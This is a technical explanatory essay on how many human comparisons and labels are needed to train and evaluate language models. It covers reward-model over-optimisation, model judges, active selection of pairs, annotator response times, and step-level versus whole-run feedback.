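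Collecting more data from the same source may not solve this. Zhu and colleagues constructed a case with only four possible outputs in which picking the output with the highest fitted score loses at least 0.1 of reward on average, however many comparisons the developer collects. Rarely compared outputs are especially risky. An output that wins its only comparison by chance gets the highest score the model allows, because the data contain no comparison it lost.

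Their remedy is to be pessimistic about uncertain scores. The developer considers every set of weights that is reasonably consistent with the data and judges each policy (a way of choosing outputs) by the lowest average score that any of those weights gives it. In the four-output case, the loss then shrinks in proportion to 1/√M. In general, the loss is at most the error bound above multiplied by a coverage term, which is small when the comparisons include the kinds of features that the best outputs have. Zhu and colleagues also proved that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Developers can't run the procedure exactly with large neural networks, but they get a similar effect by penalising a system for moving away from its original behaviour, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT.

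### What more comparisons buy

Such penalties are a response to *over-optimisation*, in which strong optimisation against a reward model finds outputs that the model overrates. In experiments by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton (2023), the true quality of outputs first rose as optimisation became stronger, and then levelled off or fell. More comparisons make the reward model more accurate and so allow stronger optimisation. The 2023 experiments did not produce a clear rule for how much stronger the optimisation can be, but *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposed one.

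The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, measures how far a system has moved from its starting policy. To calculate it, one takes the new system's outputs, works out how many times as likely each has become, and averages the natural logarithms of those ratios. Suppose the starting system is equally likely to give any of a thousand answers, and the new one chooses with equal probability among only the best hundred. Each of those hundred is now ten times as likely, so D is ln 10, or about 2.3.

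The theoretical model is simple. Every possible response has a true score, drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response suitable with probability p. People compare M pairs, which someone has chosen without knowing the scores or the prompt. The system then sees the results and the prompt and picks a suitable response, while keeping its average divergence from the starting policy within D. Aouad and colleagues proved that the gain, meaning the average improvement in true score over the starting policy, is at most

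σ × √(2 × min{D, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The gain is therefore limited by whichever is smaller, the permitted divergence or the logarithm of the amount of data.

D limits how far the average score can rise because high scores are rare. Raising the average of a normal distribution by t standard deviations requires a divergence of at least t²/2, so a divergence of D allows an increase of at most √(2D) standard deviations.

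M limits the gain because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which on average at most 2pM suit the prompt. The comparisons give no information about other responses, so choosing an uncompared response gains nothing on average. At best, the system picks the highest-scoring of about 2pM responses. The chance that a normal score is more than t standard deviations above the mean falls roughly as e^(−t²/2). The best of m responses therefore scores about t standard deviations above the mean, where m × e^(−t²/2) = 1, which gives t = √(2 ln m).

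A developer can get close to this limit by comparing every pair among √(2M) responses, which takes at most M comparisons and gives their full order. The system then draws as many suitable responses from this group as D allows and picks the best. Since ln √M is half of ln M, the gain for large M and D is within a factor of √2 of the upper bound. The gain has the same order of growth if people's answers follow the Bradley–Terry model instead of being exact, because each response's share of wins against many opponents becomes a reliable guide to its score.

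When the data are the limiting factor and M is very large, the gain is proportional to √(ln M):

| Comparisons | √(ln M) | Gain relative to 1,000 comparisons |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 2.63 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 3.03 | 1.15 |
| 100,000 | 3.39 | 1.29 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.72 | 1.41 |
| 1,000,000,000,000 | 5.26 | 2.00 |

Doubling the gain requires multiplying ln M by four, which means raising M to the fourth power. A developer who started with 1,000 comparisons would need a trillion, which would take about 33 billion hours at two minutes each. The permitted divergence would also have to be four times as large.

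This rule is the limiting form, and the number of comparisons needed can grow less steeply for smaller datasets. If only 1% of responses suit a given prompt, 1,000 comparisons give an effective pM of 10. Doubling the gain then requires a pM of 10,000, or about a million comparisons. That is a thousand times as many as before, whereas the limiting rule would require a billion times as many.

### Testing the square-root-of-log law

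In the experiment, Aouad and colleagues replaced the human annotator with Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, a reward model with 70 billion parameters, and treated its scores as the truth. They took 1,000 prompts from a public chatbot site, sampled 600 responses to each from a small language model, and split these into 300 pairs per prompt. The large reward model labelled the pairs, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, or proxies, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the labels. They varied M, the total number of comparisons, from 600 to 300,000 by changing the number of prompts from 2 to 1,000 while keeping 300 comparisons per prompt.

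They then tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. In one version, they picked the response with the highest proxy score out of N. In the other, called tilting, the chance of choosing a response grew exponentially with its proxy score. In both, they varied the selection strength and recorded the highest true score reached. Some proxies learned from exact labels and others from noisy ones, 33.6% of which differed from the exact labels.

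The table compares four possible curves, each with two adjustable constants, for how the peak grew with M. It gives the share of the variation (R²) that each curve explained in four of the tilting experiments.

| Proxy and labels | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|:---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.6B, exact | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.795 | 0.564 |
| 0.6B, noisy | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 | 0.527 |
| 1.7B, noisy | 0.953 | 0.948 | 0.734 | 0.502 |
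| 4B, exact | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The experiment clearly rules out growth in proportion to M or √M. The evidence for √(log M) over log M is much weaker. With the smallest proxy, statistical tests found no significant difference between the two, and log M fitted slightly better when the labels were noisy. With exact labels, the tests favoured √(log M) for both larger proxies.

The two curves are hard to tell apart because they have nearly the same shape over this range. If they agree at 600 and at 300,000 comparisons, then at 300 million the log M curve predicts a rise only 14% larger than the other curve does. The choice between them hardly matters to a developer deciding whether to buy ten times as many labels. It matters more for long extrapolations, since a gain proportional to log M would double when M is squared. The fitted curves also include a constant term, so no such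 doubling rule applies to them exactly.

The fit is better evidence for slow growth than for the theory's explanation of it. In the theory, comparisons give no information about responses that nobody compared, apart from a rough allowance, through p, for overlap between prompts. But the proxies scored new responses to new prompts, which they could do only by learning features. All four curves also rise without limit, so the comparison did not test one that levels off, such as a ceiling minus a shortfall proportional to 1/√M, a natural guess from the result of Zhu and colleagues. The theory's assumption of normally distributed scores seems less of a problem, because the true scores were skewed for the four prompts that the researchers examined and the curve still fitted well.

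The annotator was also more consistent than people are. Even its noisy labels came from a single set of scores and followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, while human annotators disagree about what makes an answer good. The pairs were also not chosen adaptively, based on earlier labels. Aouad and colleagues name both human preferences and adaptive collection as subjects for future work. In their model, adaptive collection could help only modestly, because the best of 2M responses scores at most about √2 times as far above the mean as the best of √(2M).

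### Replacing the human judge with a model

At $1.30 per comparison, the 300,000 labels would have cost $390,000 if crowdworkers had provided them. Developers would also like a language model to replace people in judging most of a new system's outputs. But the judge may be biased. A judge that answers 84% of a test's questions correctly will mark a better system wrong on every question that the system gets right and the judge gets wrong. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) show in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that this bias can completely reverse a ranking of systems that are all better than the judge.

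A small number of human verdicts can correct the model's bias. The model judges every output, and people judge a random sample. The average difference between their verdicts on that sample estimates the model's bias, which the developer then subtracts. The result is right on average, but the estimate of the bias is uncertain, and making it precise takes human verdicts. Dorner and colleagues asked how many human verdicts this method saves.

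Even with unlimited verdicts from a model judge, the number of human verdicts an evaluation needs falls by a factor of at most 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. Dorner and colleagues proved that no unbiased method can exceed this limit when all verdicts are yes or no and people judge a random sample. They also proved that ρ² is at most one half if the judge agrees with people at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated system gets a good verdict. The factor is then at most two, so an evaluation that would need 2,000 verdicts from people alone still needs at least 1,000.

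For example, suppose a system gives good answers 90% of the time, and a judge model's verdicts are also right 90% of the time. In the most favourable case, the judge catches every bad answer and errs only by rejecting good ones. It then rejects 20% of the answers, and only half of those are bad. The squared correlation is 0.44, and each human verdict counts as 1.8. If the judge instead misses half the bad answers and wrongly rejects the same number of good ones, each human verdict counts as only 1.25. As systems improve, their failures become rarer, and a judge that makes just as many errors has trouble finding them.

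A judge can often agree with people without reducing the number of human verdicts the developer needs. People approve 90% of this system's answers, so a judge that approved a random 90% would agree with them 82% of the time and have no overall bias. Its verdicts would still give no information about which answers people approve.

In tests on MMLU (multiple-choice questions) and MT-Bench (expert comparisons of chatbot answers), the multiplier with yes-or-no verdicts stayed below two except when leading models judged the much weaker LLaMA2-7B. On MMLU it was often far below two. Letting the judge express uncertainty helped somewhat, but the multiplier still stayed below two for systems close to the judge's level. Today's judges are far stronger than the 2024 models used in these tests, but newly released systems have improved too, and the theorem concerns the judge's error rate relative to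 that of the system it evaluates.

The multiplier can exceed two when the judge makes fewer mistakes than the system, and can reach four when it makes half as many. This can happen when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when there is enough data to train a specialised judge. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) finds that a corrected model judge has its greatest advantage over human-only evaluation when the system succeeds about half the time. At that success rate, a judge that is right 90% of the time has a squared correlation of 0.64, which gives a multiplier of 2.8.

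Disagreement among people also limits how much a model judge can help. Suppose that 73% of people prefer the better of two answers, as in the earlier Bradley–Terry example, and that the judge always knows which one is better. If the system under evaluation has the better answer in half the pairs, the judge's squared correlation with individual human choices is only 0.21, and the multiplier is 1.27. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) likewise concludes that human sampling remains necessary, because even a highly accurate judge cannot reproduce individual choices.

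Adding more model judges also doesn't help much, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) had 32 models label items from three language-inference tasks that already had many human labels. The whole panel predicted the distribution of people's answers about as accurately as a sample of two to four human labels per item. By extrapolation, even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth no more than four human labels per item.

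Dorner and colleagues left open whether choosing more carefully which outputs people judge could save more. One approach is to sort outputs into groups by the model's score and have people judge the same share of each group. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested this on four datasets of human judgements. Once they had sorted the outputs into ten groups, the best fixed correction based on the model's scores reduced the squared error by only another 1% to 5%. Sorting and correcting rely largely on the same information, so their savings largely overlap. Having people judge a larger share of some groups than of others sometimes reduced the error further, but it could also increase the error when the model was confident about outputs on which people's verdicts varied.

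The theorem also covers only unbiased methods, and with very few human labels it can be worth accepting some bias. *DIAL* (2026) starts from the consensus of 21 model judges and adjusts it using a small number of human comparisons. The smallest sets of human comparisons often couldn't produce finite Bradley–Terry scores on their own, which happens, for example, when one competitor has won every comparison it was in. The combined method still predicted new human choices well. With so few human comparisons, its accuracy depends heavily on the judges' consensus, and checking that consensus for a new kind of task requires more human comparisons.

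## Choosing which pairs to show to people

The bounds on reward-model error apply to a given set of compared pairs, which developers often draw at random. Many of these comparisons add little information. If the reward model already correctly predicts that 99 people in 100 will prefer one of two answers, another label on that pair hardly changes the model.

In *active selection*, the developer uses the labels collected so far to choose which pairs people judge next. The developer fits a reward model to those labels, estimates how uncertain the model's predictions are, and scores each candidate pair by how useful its label is likely to be. People then judge the highest-scoring pair, or a batch of high-scoring pairs, and the developer refits the model before choosing again.

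Liu and colleagues give a formula for how much information one answer provides when the reward is a weighted sum of features. Suppose two outputs differ in a single feature by an amount x, and people prefer the first with probability p. Under the Bradley–Terry model, one answer gives p(1 − p)x² units of information about that feature's weight, and the variance of the estimated weight is roughly one divided by the total information. For the same x, an even split gives 0.25x², about 25 times as much as the 0.0099x² from a 99:1 split. Nearly identical outputs also split people evenly, but their x is close to zero, so the answer gives almost no information.

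### Four ways to score a pair

Suppose a developer can afford one more comparison and has four candidate pairs. The reward model estimates the score difference for each pair, with a range of two standard errors on either side. The last three columns give the scores that the rules below assign to each pair.

| Pair | Estimated difference | Range | Volume removed | Ensemble gap | Doubt about the sign |
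|---:|---:|:---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 5.0 | 1.0 to 9.0 | 1.3% | 5 points | −1.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | −0.4 to 4.4 | 6.8% | 27 points | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1.0 | −0.6 to 2.6 | 5.8% | 31 points | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.1 | −0.7 to 0.9 | 1.9% | 20 points | 0.7 |

A *G-optimal* design minimizes the largest uncertainty about any pair. The usual one-step version selects the pair with the widest range, which is pair 1.

A *D-optimal* design reduces uncertainty about the weights of all the features together. The weights that fit the data reasonably well form an ellipsoid, and the design picks the pair whose answer would shrink its volume most. If s is the standard error of a pair's estimated difference, one answer divides the volume by √(1 + p(1 − p)s²). Pair 1 has the largest s, but nearly everyone would give the same answer, so the volume would shrink by only 1.3%. The design picks pair 2, which would shrink the volume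 most, by 6.8%.

An *ensemble* is a group of reward models that learn from the same labels but start from different random values. Their predictions tend to differ only where the labels don't determine the answer. The rule picks the pair for which their predictions vary most. In the table, the ensemble has two members, one a standard error below the estimate and one a standard error above. For pair 3, one predicts that 55% of people will prefer the first output and the other predicts 86%, a gap of 31 points.

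The remaining rule concerns only which output is better. It subtracts the size of the estimated difference from half the width of the range. Pair 1 scores 4 − 5 = −1, which is negative because its whole range lies above zero, so its order is already clear. Pair 4 scores highest, at 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. An older rule, *uncertainty sampling*, picks the pair with the smallest estimated difference. It would also choose pair 4, even if the range were 0.09 to 0.11 and the order would already be clear.

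### Settling which output is better

Zhao and Jun (2026) developed the rule about signs in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*. They ask how many labels it takes to predict the better output in every pair from a fixed pool, with at most a small chance δ of any mistake.

Suppose the developer divides M labels among the pairs in certain shares. The variance of a pair's estimated difference is then V/M, where V depends on the shares. The order of the pair is clear once the standard error, √(V/M), is a small fraction of the true difference D, so M has to be proportional to V/D². The slowest pair determines the total, and the best shares are those that achieve

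ρ* = min over shares of the largest V/D² among the pairs.

A G-optimal design minimises the largest V and ignores D, so it spends labels on pairs whose order is already obvious.

The developer doesn't know D in advance, so Zhao and Jun's method starts with a G-optimal warm-up and then works in rounds. In each round it drops the pairs whose estimated difference exceeds a threshold, calculates new shares for the rest, and halves the threshold. At the end, people answer all the questions from these rounds again. The proof requires this repetition because the confidence bound applies only to questions chosen without using their answers.

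The number of labels is at most proportional to ρ*, plus a number of warm-up labels that grows roughly as k², ignoring logarithmic factors. The warm-up is far too long to be practical. With ten features, 100 pairs, a 5% risk of error and no split more lopsided than 73:27, the formula requires about three million warm-up labels. Zhao and Jun used 5k in their simulation instead.

They also proved that any method with the same guarantee needs at least 8p(1 − p) × ρ* × log(1/(2.4δ)) labels on average, where p is the probability for the most lopsided pair. It needs this many because it has to distinguish the true weights from the most similar weights that would reverse some pair. The factor 8p(1 − p) is at least about 1.6 if no split exceeds 73:27, but only 0.08 if the most lopsided pair splits 99:1. The method is therefore provably close to the best possible only when no pair is very one-sided.

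A simpler greedy version selects the pair whose sign is currently most uncertain. Zhao and Jun tested it on recorded human choices from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless answers. They kept a small language model fixed, trained only a weighted sum of its features, and requested labels in batches of 50. Over 50 runs, the greedy rule predicted held-out choices more accurately than random selection and four other active rules. One of these, D-optimal selection, did well early and then stopped improving. Uncertainty sampling started slowly and nearly caught up.

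The resulting reward models also picked better answers from sets of eight, when scored by two larger reward models. The advantage was smaller over D-optimal selection than over some other rules, and some of the confidence intervals included zero.

Choosing only pairs with small differences is risky, as a simulation with 100 artificial pairs showed. Forty of the pairs were hard, and they all depended on nearly the same combination of features. Uncertainty sampling concentrated on these pairs and provided little information about the other features, so many of the easy pairs remained unsettled.

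### When the order of growth changes

Zhao and Jun give an example in which the choice of rule greatly changes the number of labels needed. Each of the k pairs depends on a different feature. The score difference is 1 in every pair except the last, where it is a small number ε. Always asking about the pair with the widest range spreads the questions almost evenly. The last pair needs on the order of 1/ε² labels, so every pair gets about that many and the total is k/ε², ignoring constants and logarithms. The sign rule stops asking about the easy pairs once their order is clear, so its total is k + 1/ε². With 100 features and ε = 0.1, that is 200 labels instead of 10,000.

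Here the two totals have different orders of growth only if the number of features, k, and the difficulty of the hardest pair increase together. Both totals grow in proportion to k if ε stays at 0.1, and as 1/ε² if k stays fixed while ε shrinks. But if ε shrinks as 1/√k, one total grows as k² and the other as k.

If a developer wants accurate weights and not just the right order, active selection can reduce the standard error by a constant factor, but it cannot make the error fall faster than 1/√M, where M is the number of answers. One answer carries at most x²/4 units of information about a weight, because p(1 − p) is never more than a quarter, so M answers carry at most M times the largest such amount. The constant factor can still be large. A developer whose random pairs mostly split 99:1 collects information 25 times as slowly as one who finds evenly split pairs with equally large feature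 differences.

When people never make mistakes, active selection can change the order of growth even for a fixed number of features, as in Jamieson and Nowak's k log n result.

### Ten times fewer labels in a simulation

The largest reported saving for language models comes from Google DeepMind. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a model with nine billion parameters on up to 200,000 prompts, collecting one comparison per prompt in batches of 64. They compared four procedures:

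- *Offline* training collects all the labels on answers from the starting model, then fits a reward model, and then trains the language model against it.
- *Periodic* training repeats this process every 400 batches, with new answers from the latest model.
- *Online* training updates both models after every batch. It samples 16 answers to each prompt and requests a label for two of them, chosen at random.
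- *Information-directed exploration* also updates after every batch, but it chooses the two answers with an ensemble.

In the last procedure, 100 small networks share most of the reward model, so the ensemble adds well under 5% to the number of parameters. Sixteen answers form 120 pairs. For each pair, every ensemble member predicts the probability that a person would prefer the first answer, and the procedure requests a label for the pair whose predictions have the largest variance.

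Asghari and colleagues measured how often the trained model's answers beat the starting model's on 1,000 new prompts. With fewer than 20,000 labels, information-directed exploration did as well as offline training with 200,000.

Choosing pairs accounts for only part of this tenfold reduction. In offline training, the model keeps learning from the starting model's answers, whereas the online procedures collect labels on the current model's answers, which improve during training. The improvement from offline to online training comes from both this updating and some changes to the training itself. One of these changes was adding a small constant to the training signal, without which performance eventually collapsed.

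The further saving in labels from information-directed exploration comes mostly from how it chooses pairs, although its reward model also has different final layers. Asghari and colleagues report that similar layers did not help the other procedures. They plot a curve for each procedure but don't state how many labels each step saves.

The labels in this experiment came from a simulator instead of people. The simulator was a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It scored both answers in a pair and picked one at random according to the Bradley–Terry probabilities. The same simulator then judged the results. As in Aouad's experiment, all the labels came from a single set of scores, and the experiment didn't account for fatigue or the extra time people take over difficult pairs.

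The paper also projects a thousandfold saving, with one million actively chosen labels matching a billion offline ones. This figure comes from fitting the curve

win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

to each procedure's results, where n is the number of labels and a and b are constants. For the saving to rise from ten to a thousand, b has to be about twice as large for the active procedure. The number of offline labels needed would then grow roughly as the square of the number of active ones, which is a change in the order of growth. But the offline experiment stopped at 200,000 labels, and the projection extends its curve 5,000 times further.

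A large saving in labels may also improve quality only slightly, because under the square-root-of-log law, increasing the number of labels from 20,000 to 160,000 raises the gain by just 10%.

### Other evidence on choosing pairs

Asghari and colleagues estimate that earlier methods reduced the number of labels needed two- to fivefold, on a narrower range of prompts. In an earlier experiment from the same group, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024, *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*) found a larger reduction. They kept the language model fixed and trained only the reward model, which then picked the best of 100 answers. Differences between procedures therefore came from how they chose pairs and represented uncertainty. The best procedure needed about 3,000 simulated labels to match what random pairs achieved with 30,000.

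That procedure, *double Thompson sampling*, draws one ensemble member at random and takes the answer it ranks highest. It then draws other members until one ranks a different answer highest, and pairs the two answers for comparison. The variance rule that Asghari's team later used did very well early on but then fell far behind, probably because it also uses labels on answers already known to be poor, whereas double Thompson sampling concentrates on answers that might be the best. This weakness may have mattered less in the 2026 experiment, because the candidate answers improved during training.

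Other results also favour combining uncertainty with a preference for strong candidates. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) tested such mixtures on a two-variable function, and an even mixture needed the fewest comparisons. They also note that choosing pairs by ensemble disagreement worsened performance on some tasks in the 2017 work that introduced the method.

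*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest negative result. It compares random and actively chosen pairs in online direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Across four models of up to seven billion parameters, active selection did not consistently improve win rate, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long as with random pairs.

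Active selection did help with one fragile model, Gemma-2B. Training it for harmlessness on random pairs, with one of the AI judges, reduced its average score on general benchmarks by 9.6 points, with very large differences between runs. Training on actively selected pairs hardly changed the score.

This experiment tested only one selection rule. It first chose the prompts on which the model's answers were most uncertain, then took the pairs with the largest predicted difference in reward. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the labels of those pairs are the easiest to predict, so the result is weak evidence against rules based on disagreement or on uncertainty about which answer has the higher reward. The extra time was computing time, which matters less when a person needs several minutes for each label.

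AI systems supplied the labels in Oh's experiment too. Zhao and Jun used choices that people had made long before the algorithm selected the pairs. None of these experiments had people judge newly selected pairs, so they don't show how many hours of human work active selection saves.

### Hard pairs and human time

Pairs with an uncertain outcome are often near-ties, and people decide more slowly and less consistently when their preference is weak. Collecting fewer labels might therefore not reduce the hours people spend labeling.

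A standard model from psychology gives a rough estimate of this effect. In the version that *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses, a person gathers noisy evidence until it favours one option by a fixed amount, and the choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. If the score difference is r, the average decision time is tanh(r/2)/(r/2) times that for an exact tie, where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. The table combines this ratio with the information formula for pairs whose features differ by the same amount. Every column is scaled so that an exact tie equals 1.

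| Split | Decision time | Information per answer | Information per unit of decision time |
|:---|---:|---:|---:|
| 50:50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 73:27 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| 88:12 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| 95:5 | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| 99:1 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

A tie takes 2.3 times as long to decide as a 99:1 pair but provides 25 times as much information, or about eleven times as much per minute of deciding. Counting reading time increases this advantage, because people have to read both outputs whether the choice is easy or hard. In this model, slow answers reduce the benefit of active selection but don't eliminate it.

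The objection is stronger when the developer insists on settling every pair. Near-ties then use most of the labels, because the number a pair needs grows with the inverse square of the gap in score. In Zhao and Jun's example with 100 features, reducing ε to 0.01 raises the sign rule's total to about 10,100 labels, of which 10,000 go to one pair on which preferences split 50.25% to 49.75%. Choosing the wrong output in that pair would lower the score by only 0.01.

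The ensemble rule largely avoids this waste because it stops requesting comparisons once its members' predictions agree on a nearly even split. In one of Asghari's examples, the task was to classify a comment as positive or negative. The pair with the least disagreement was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the most was "positive" and "Neutral."

People may also declare a tie instead of choosing. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare answers from two chatbots. The median share of ties was 11.4% across pairs of chatbots and 21.1% across closely matched pairs. If ties give no usable label, a developer needs about 12% more judgements for closely matched pairs than for typical ones, which is a small increase compared with a tenfold reduction.

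Comparing long outputs is slow even without active selection. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took 419 seconds to choose between two long answers to a deliberately challenging query. At that rate, 200,000 labels take about 23,000 hours and 20,000 take about 2,300. If active selection cut the number of labels tenfold, it would reduce total annotation time unless the selected pairs took about 70 minutes or more each. For a twofold cut, that threshold falls to about 14 minutes.

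A developer can also include time in the scoring rule. *Beyond Labels* (2026) chooses questions by their expected information per second, using response times measured on crowdworkers. Information per second is a better target than information per label when people are paid by the hour, but the developer has to predict how long each question will take.

Response times can also serve as data. A quick answer suggests a strong preference. If someone would pick the same option 99 times out of 100, the choice alone barely distinguishes that preference from a moderate one. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* reports simulations based on three datasets of real human decisions. Within the same total time, the algorithm found the best option more reliably when it used response times as well as choices. The benefit came mainly from easy pairs, so measuring response times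 makes those pairs more useful to show to people.

Response times are a noisy signal because some people are faster than others and some texts take longer to read. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares response times only within groups of comparable answers, such as those from the same person. With simulated response times, this method needed 61% to 83% as much data to match ordinary Bradley–Terry training.

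The choice of annotator also matters more for hard pairs. Liu and colleagues describe methods that choose the annotator together with the pair. These methods multiply the score difference in the Bradley–Terry formula by a number that represents the annotator's reliability. For a near-tie, doubling this number quadruples the information in an answer, so a specialist with twice the reliability could be the cheaper choice even if they charge three times as much.

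Finally, active selection is slow because people must label each batch before the model can choose the next. In batches of 64, collecting 20,000 labels takes 313 rounds. Even if 64 annotators work at the same time, the judging alone takes 36 hours at seven minutes per round. A developer with 10,000 annotators could label 200,000 random pairs in under two and a half hours, but would pay for ten times as many judgements.

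Larger batches reduce the number of rounds, but the developer has to choose many pairs before seeing any answers. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, choose the pairs in each batch using a version of the D-optimal rule that depends only on the pairs' features. The algorithm can therefore update the uncertainty after adding a pair, without knowing the answer, and avoid adding another that would give much the same information.

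## What changes when outputs get longer

Active selection reduces the number of comparisons, but a person still has to read two outputs for each one. Suppose an output is a series of steps, such as the lines of a proof or the actions of an AI agent, and checking a step takes 30 seconds. Comparing two 10-step outputs then takes 10 minutes, and comparing two 1,000-step outputs takes almost 17 hours.

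Length also makes each human judgment less informative about any particular step, because a verdict on a whole output carries at most one bit, however long the output is. If the person instead reports where the first error is, or that there is none, a 1,000-step output has 1,001 possible answers, so the report can carry almost 10 bits. This takes no more reading than a careful verdict on the whole output.

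Reading time per judgement grows in proportion to T. The number of judgements may also grow, at a rate that depends on how the quality of an output relates to the quality of its steps.

### One verdict on a whole run

In the simplest case, the value of an output is the sum of the rewards for its steps. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) studies this case for runs, which are complete sequences of T steps, each with a hidden reward between 0 and 1. The developer has a fixed collection of runs, each with one numerical score that is right on average but may be noisy. The goal is a policy whose average total reward is within ε of the best. Ren and Xie proved that on the order of T⁴/ε² scored runs are enough, ignoring logarithms and a term for how well the runs cover the best policy's choices, and that no method can succeed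 with fewer in the worst case.

A rough calculation shows where T⁴ comes from. Suppose each step has two options, picked at random in the recorded runs. The developer estimates an option's effect by comparing runs that include it with runs that don't. A score between 0 and T can have noise of size T, so after n runs the estimate is off by about T/√n. Over T steps, the resulting losses can add up to T²/√n, which equals ε when n = T⁴/ε².

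If the developer sees a separate reward for every step, the corresponding lower bound is T³/ε² runs. Each run then has T labels, so the total is also T⁴/ε² labels, and in the worst case step labels do not reduce the number of human judgements. They can reduce the amount of reading, because each label covers one step instead of T, if a person can judge the step without rereading the rest.

A developer willing to lose 1% of the available reward can let ε grow with T. The number of scored runs then grows as T². Runs ten times as long require 100 times as many scores, and each score takes ten times as much reading.

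This moderate growth depends on coverage. Suppose again that the recorded runs choose at random between two options per step, and that the best policy always picks the left one. At each step, the best policy goes left only twice as often as the recorded runs do, but over T steps it produces the run "left at every step" 2^T times as often, or about a million times for 20 steps. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that the difficulty of learning from whole-run feedback depends on the ratio for individual steps. Earlier analyses had used the ratio for whole runs, which made such learning look hopeless. If the per-step ratio is small and a run's reward is the sum of its step rewards, whole-run scores are no harder to learn from than step rewards, up to a power of T. They suggest that any advantage of step labels in practice probably comes from weaknesses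 in the training algorithms.

In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) studied systems that collect new runs as they learn, and found a similar polynomial bound under coverage conditions. They also showed that even short runs can be hard to learn from, by constructing a two-step problem in which the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features when only whole runs are scored. With step rewards, it grows only as the square of the number of features.

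For pairwise comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry model, Ren and Xie's guarantee has the same leading term, multiplied by a factor that grows as the logistic curve flattens. If the scale of the step rewards stays fixed, two runs of T steps can differ by up to T points, and this factor grows exponentially with T. If a one-point difference means a 73:27 split, the factor is about 300 for five steps and 44,000 for ten. The cause is the same as for the 99:1 pairs in active selection. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues' bounds for comparing whole runs contain a similar factor.

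These guarantees allow for the largest possible gap between two outputs' totals, but two runs from the same system usually differ by less. The exponential factor also disappears if people judge long outputs by their average quality per step instead of the total. The theorems don't establish whether people judge by the average or the total.

### Segments and single steps

Showing people shorter pieces also keeps the totals close together. In 2017, in early work on training AI systems from human comparisons, Paul Christiano and colleagues had people compare clips, a second or two long, of simulated robots and video games. About 900 comparisons were enough to train a simulated robot to do backflips. Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2024) note in *Exploration-Driven Policy Optimization in RLHF* that people gave feedback on fewer than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. They attribute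 this to the agent needing human answers only to estimate the reward, not for the training that follows.

How short the segments should be depends on the kind of answer people give. In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025), a person gives a thumbs up or down to each of m equal segments of a run. The chance of a thumbs up is a logistic function of the segment's total reward. The reward that the system loses while learning then contains a factor of about

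exp(T × r_max / 2m),

where r_max is the largest possible reward per step. The paper proves that no algorithm can avoid this factor, apart from an arbitrarily small change in the exponent. With 100 steps and an r_max of 0.5, the factor is about 72 billion for one verdict per run and 3.5 for 20 verdicts. In simulations with these values, the loss fell rapidly as the number of segments rose.

More segments also mean more labels per run. If the average loss per run must stay below a fixed level, the lower bound implies that the number of labels grows as m² × exp(T × r_max / m). This number is smallest when each segment has 2/r_max steps, which is four steps in the example. Labelling every step separately would take about 3.6 times as many labels as using four-step segments, and using ten-step segments would take about 3.2 times as many.

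If people score each segment numerically instead of giving it a thumbs up or down, the number of segments hardly matters. More segments provide more scores, but each score covers fewer steps, and the two effects cancel out. In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) extended both results to rewards that are weighted sums of features. They also let the algorithm choose where to cut each run, and found that equal segments gave the best guarantee.

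OpenAI's PRM800K is the best-known dataset of human labels on single steps (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023, *Let's Verify Step by Step*). Labellers read AI-written solutions to competition mathematics problems and marked each step as positive, negative or neutral. The dataset has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, or just under 11 labels per solution. By comparison, InstructGPT's reward model used rankings of whole outputs for 33,000 prompts.

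The 800,000 labels took much less work than 800,000 separate judgements would. The dataset labels each solution only up to its first error. Lightman and colleagues point out that, without an answer key, a person deciding whether a solution is correct has to look for its first mistake anyway. Labelling the steps along the way therefore takes about as much effort as judging the whole solution, and it yields more information.

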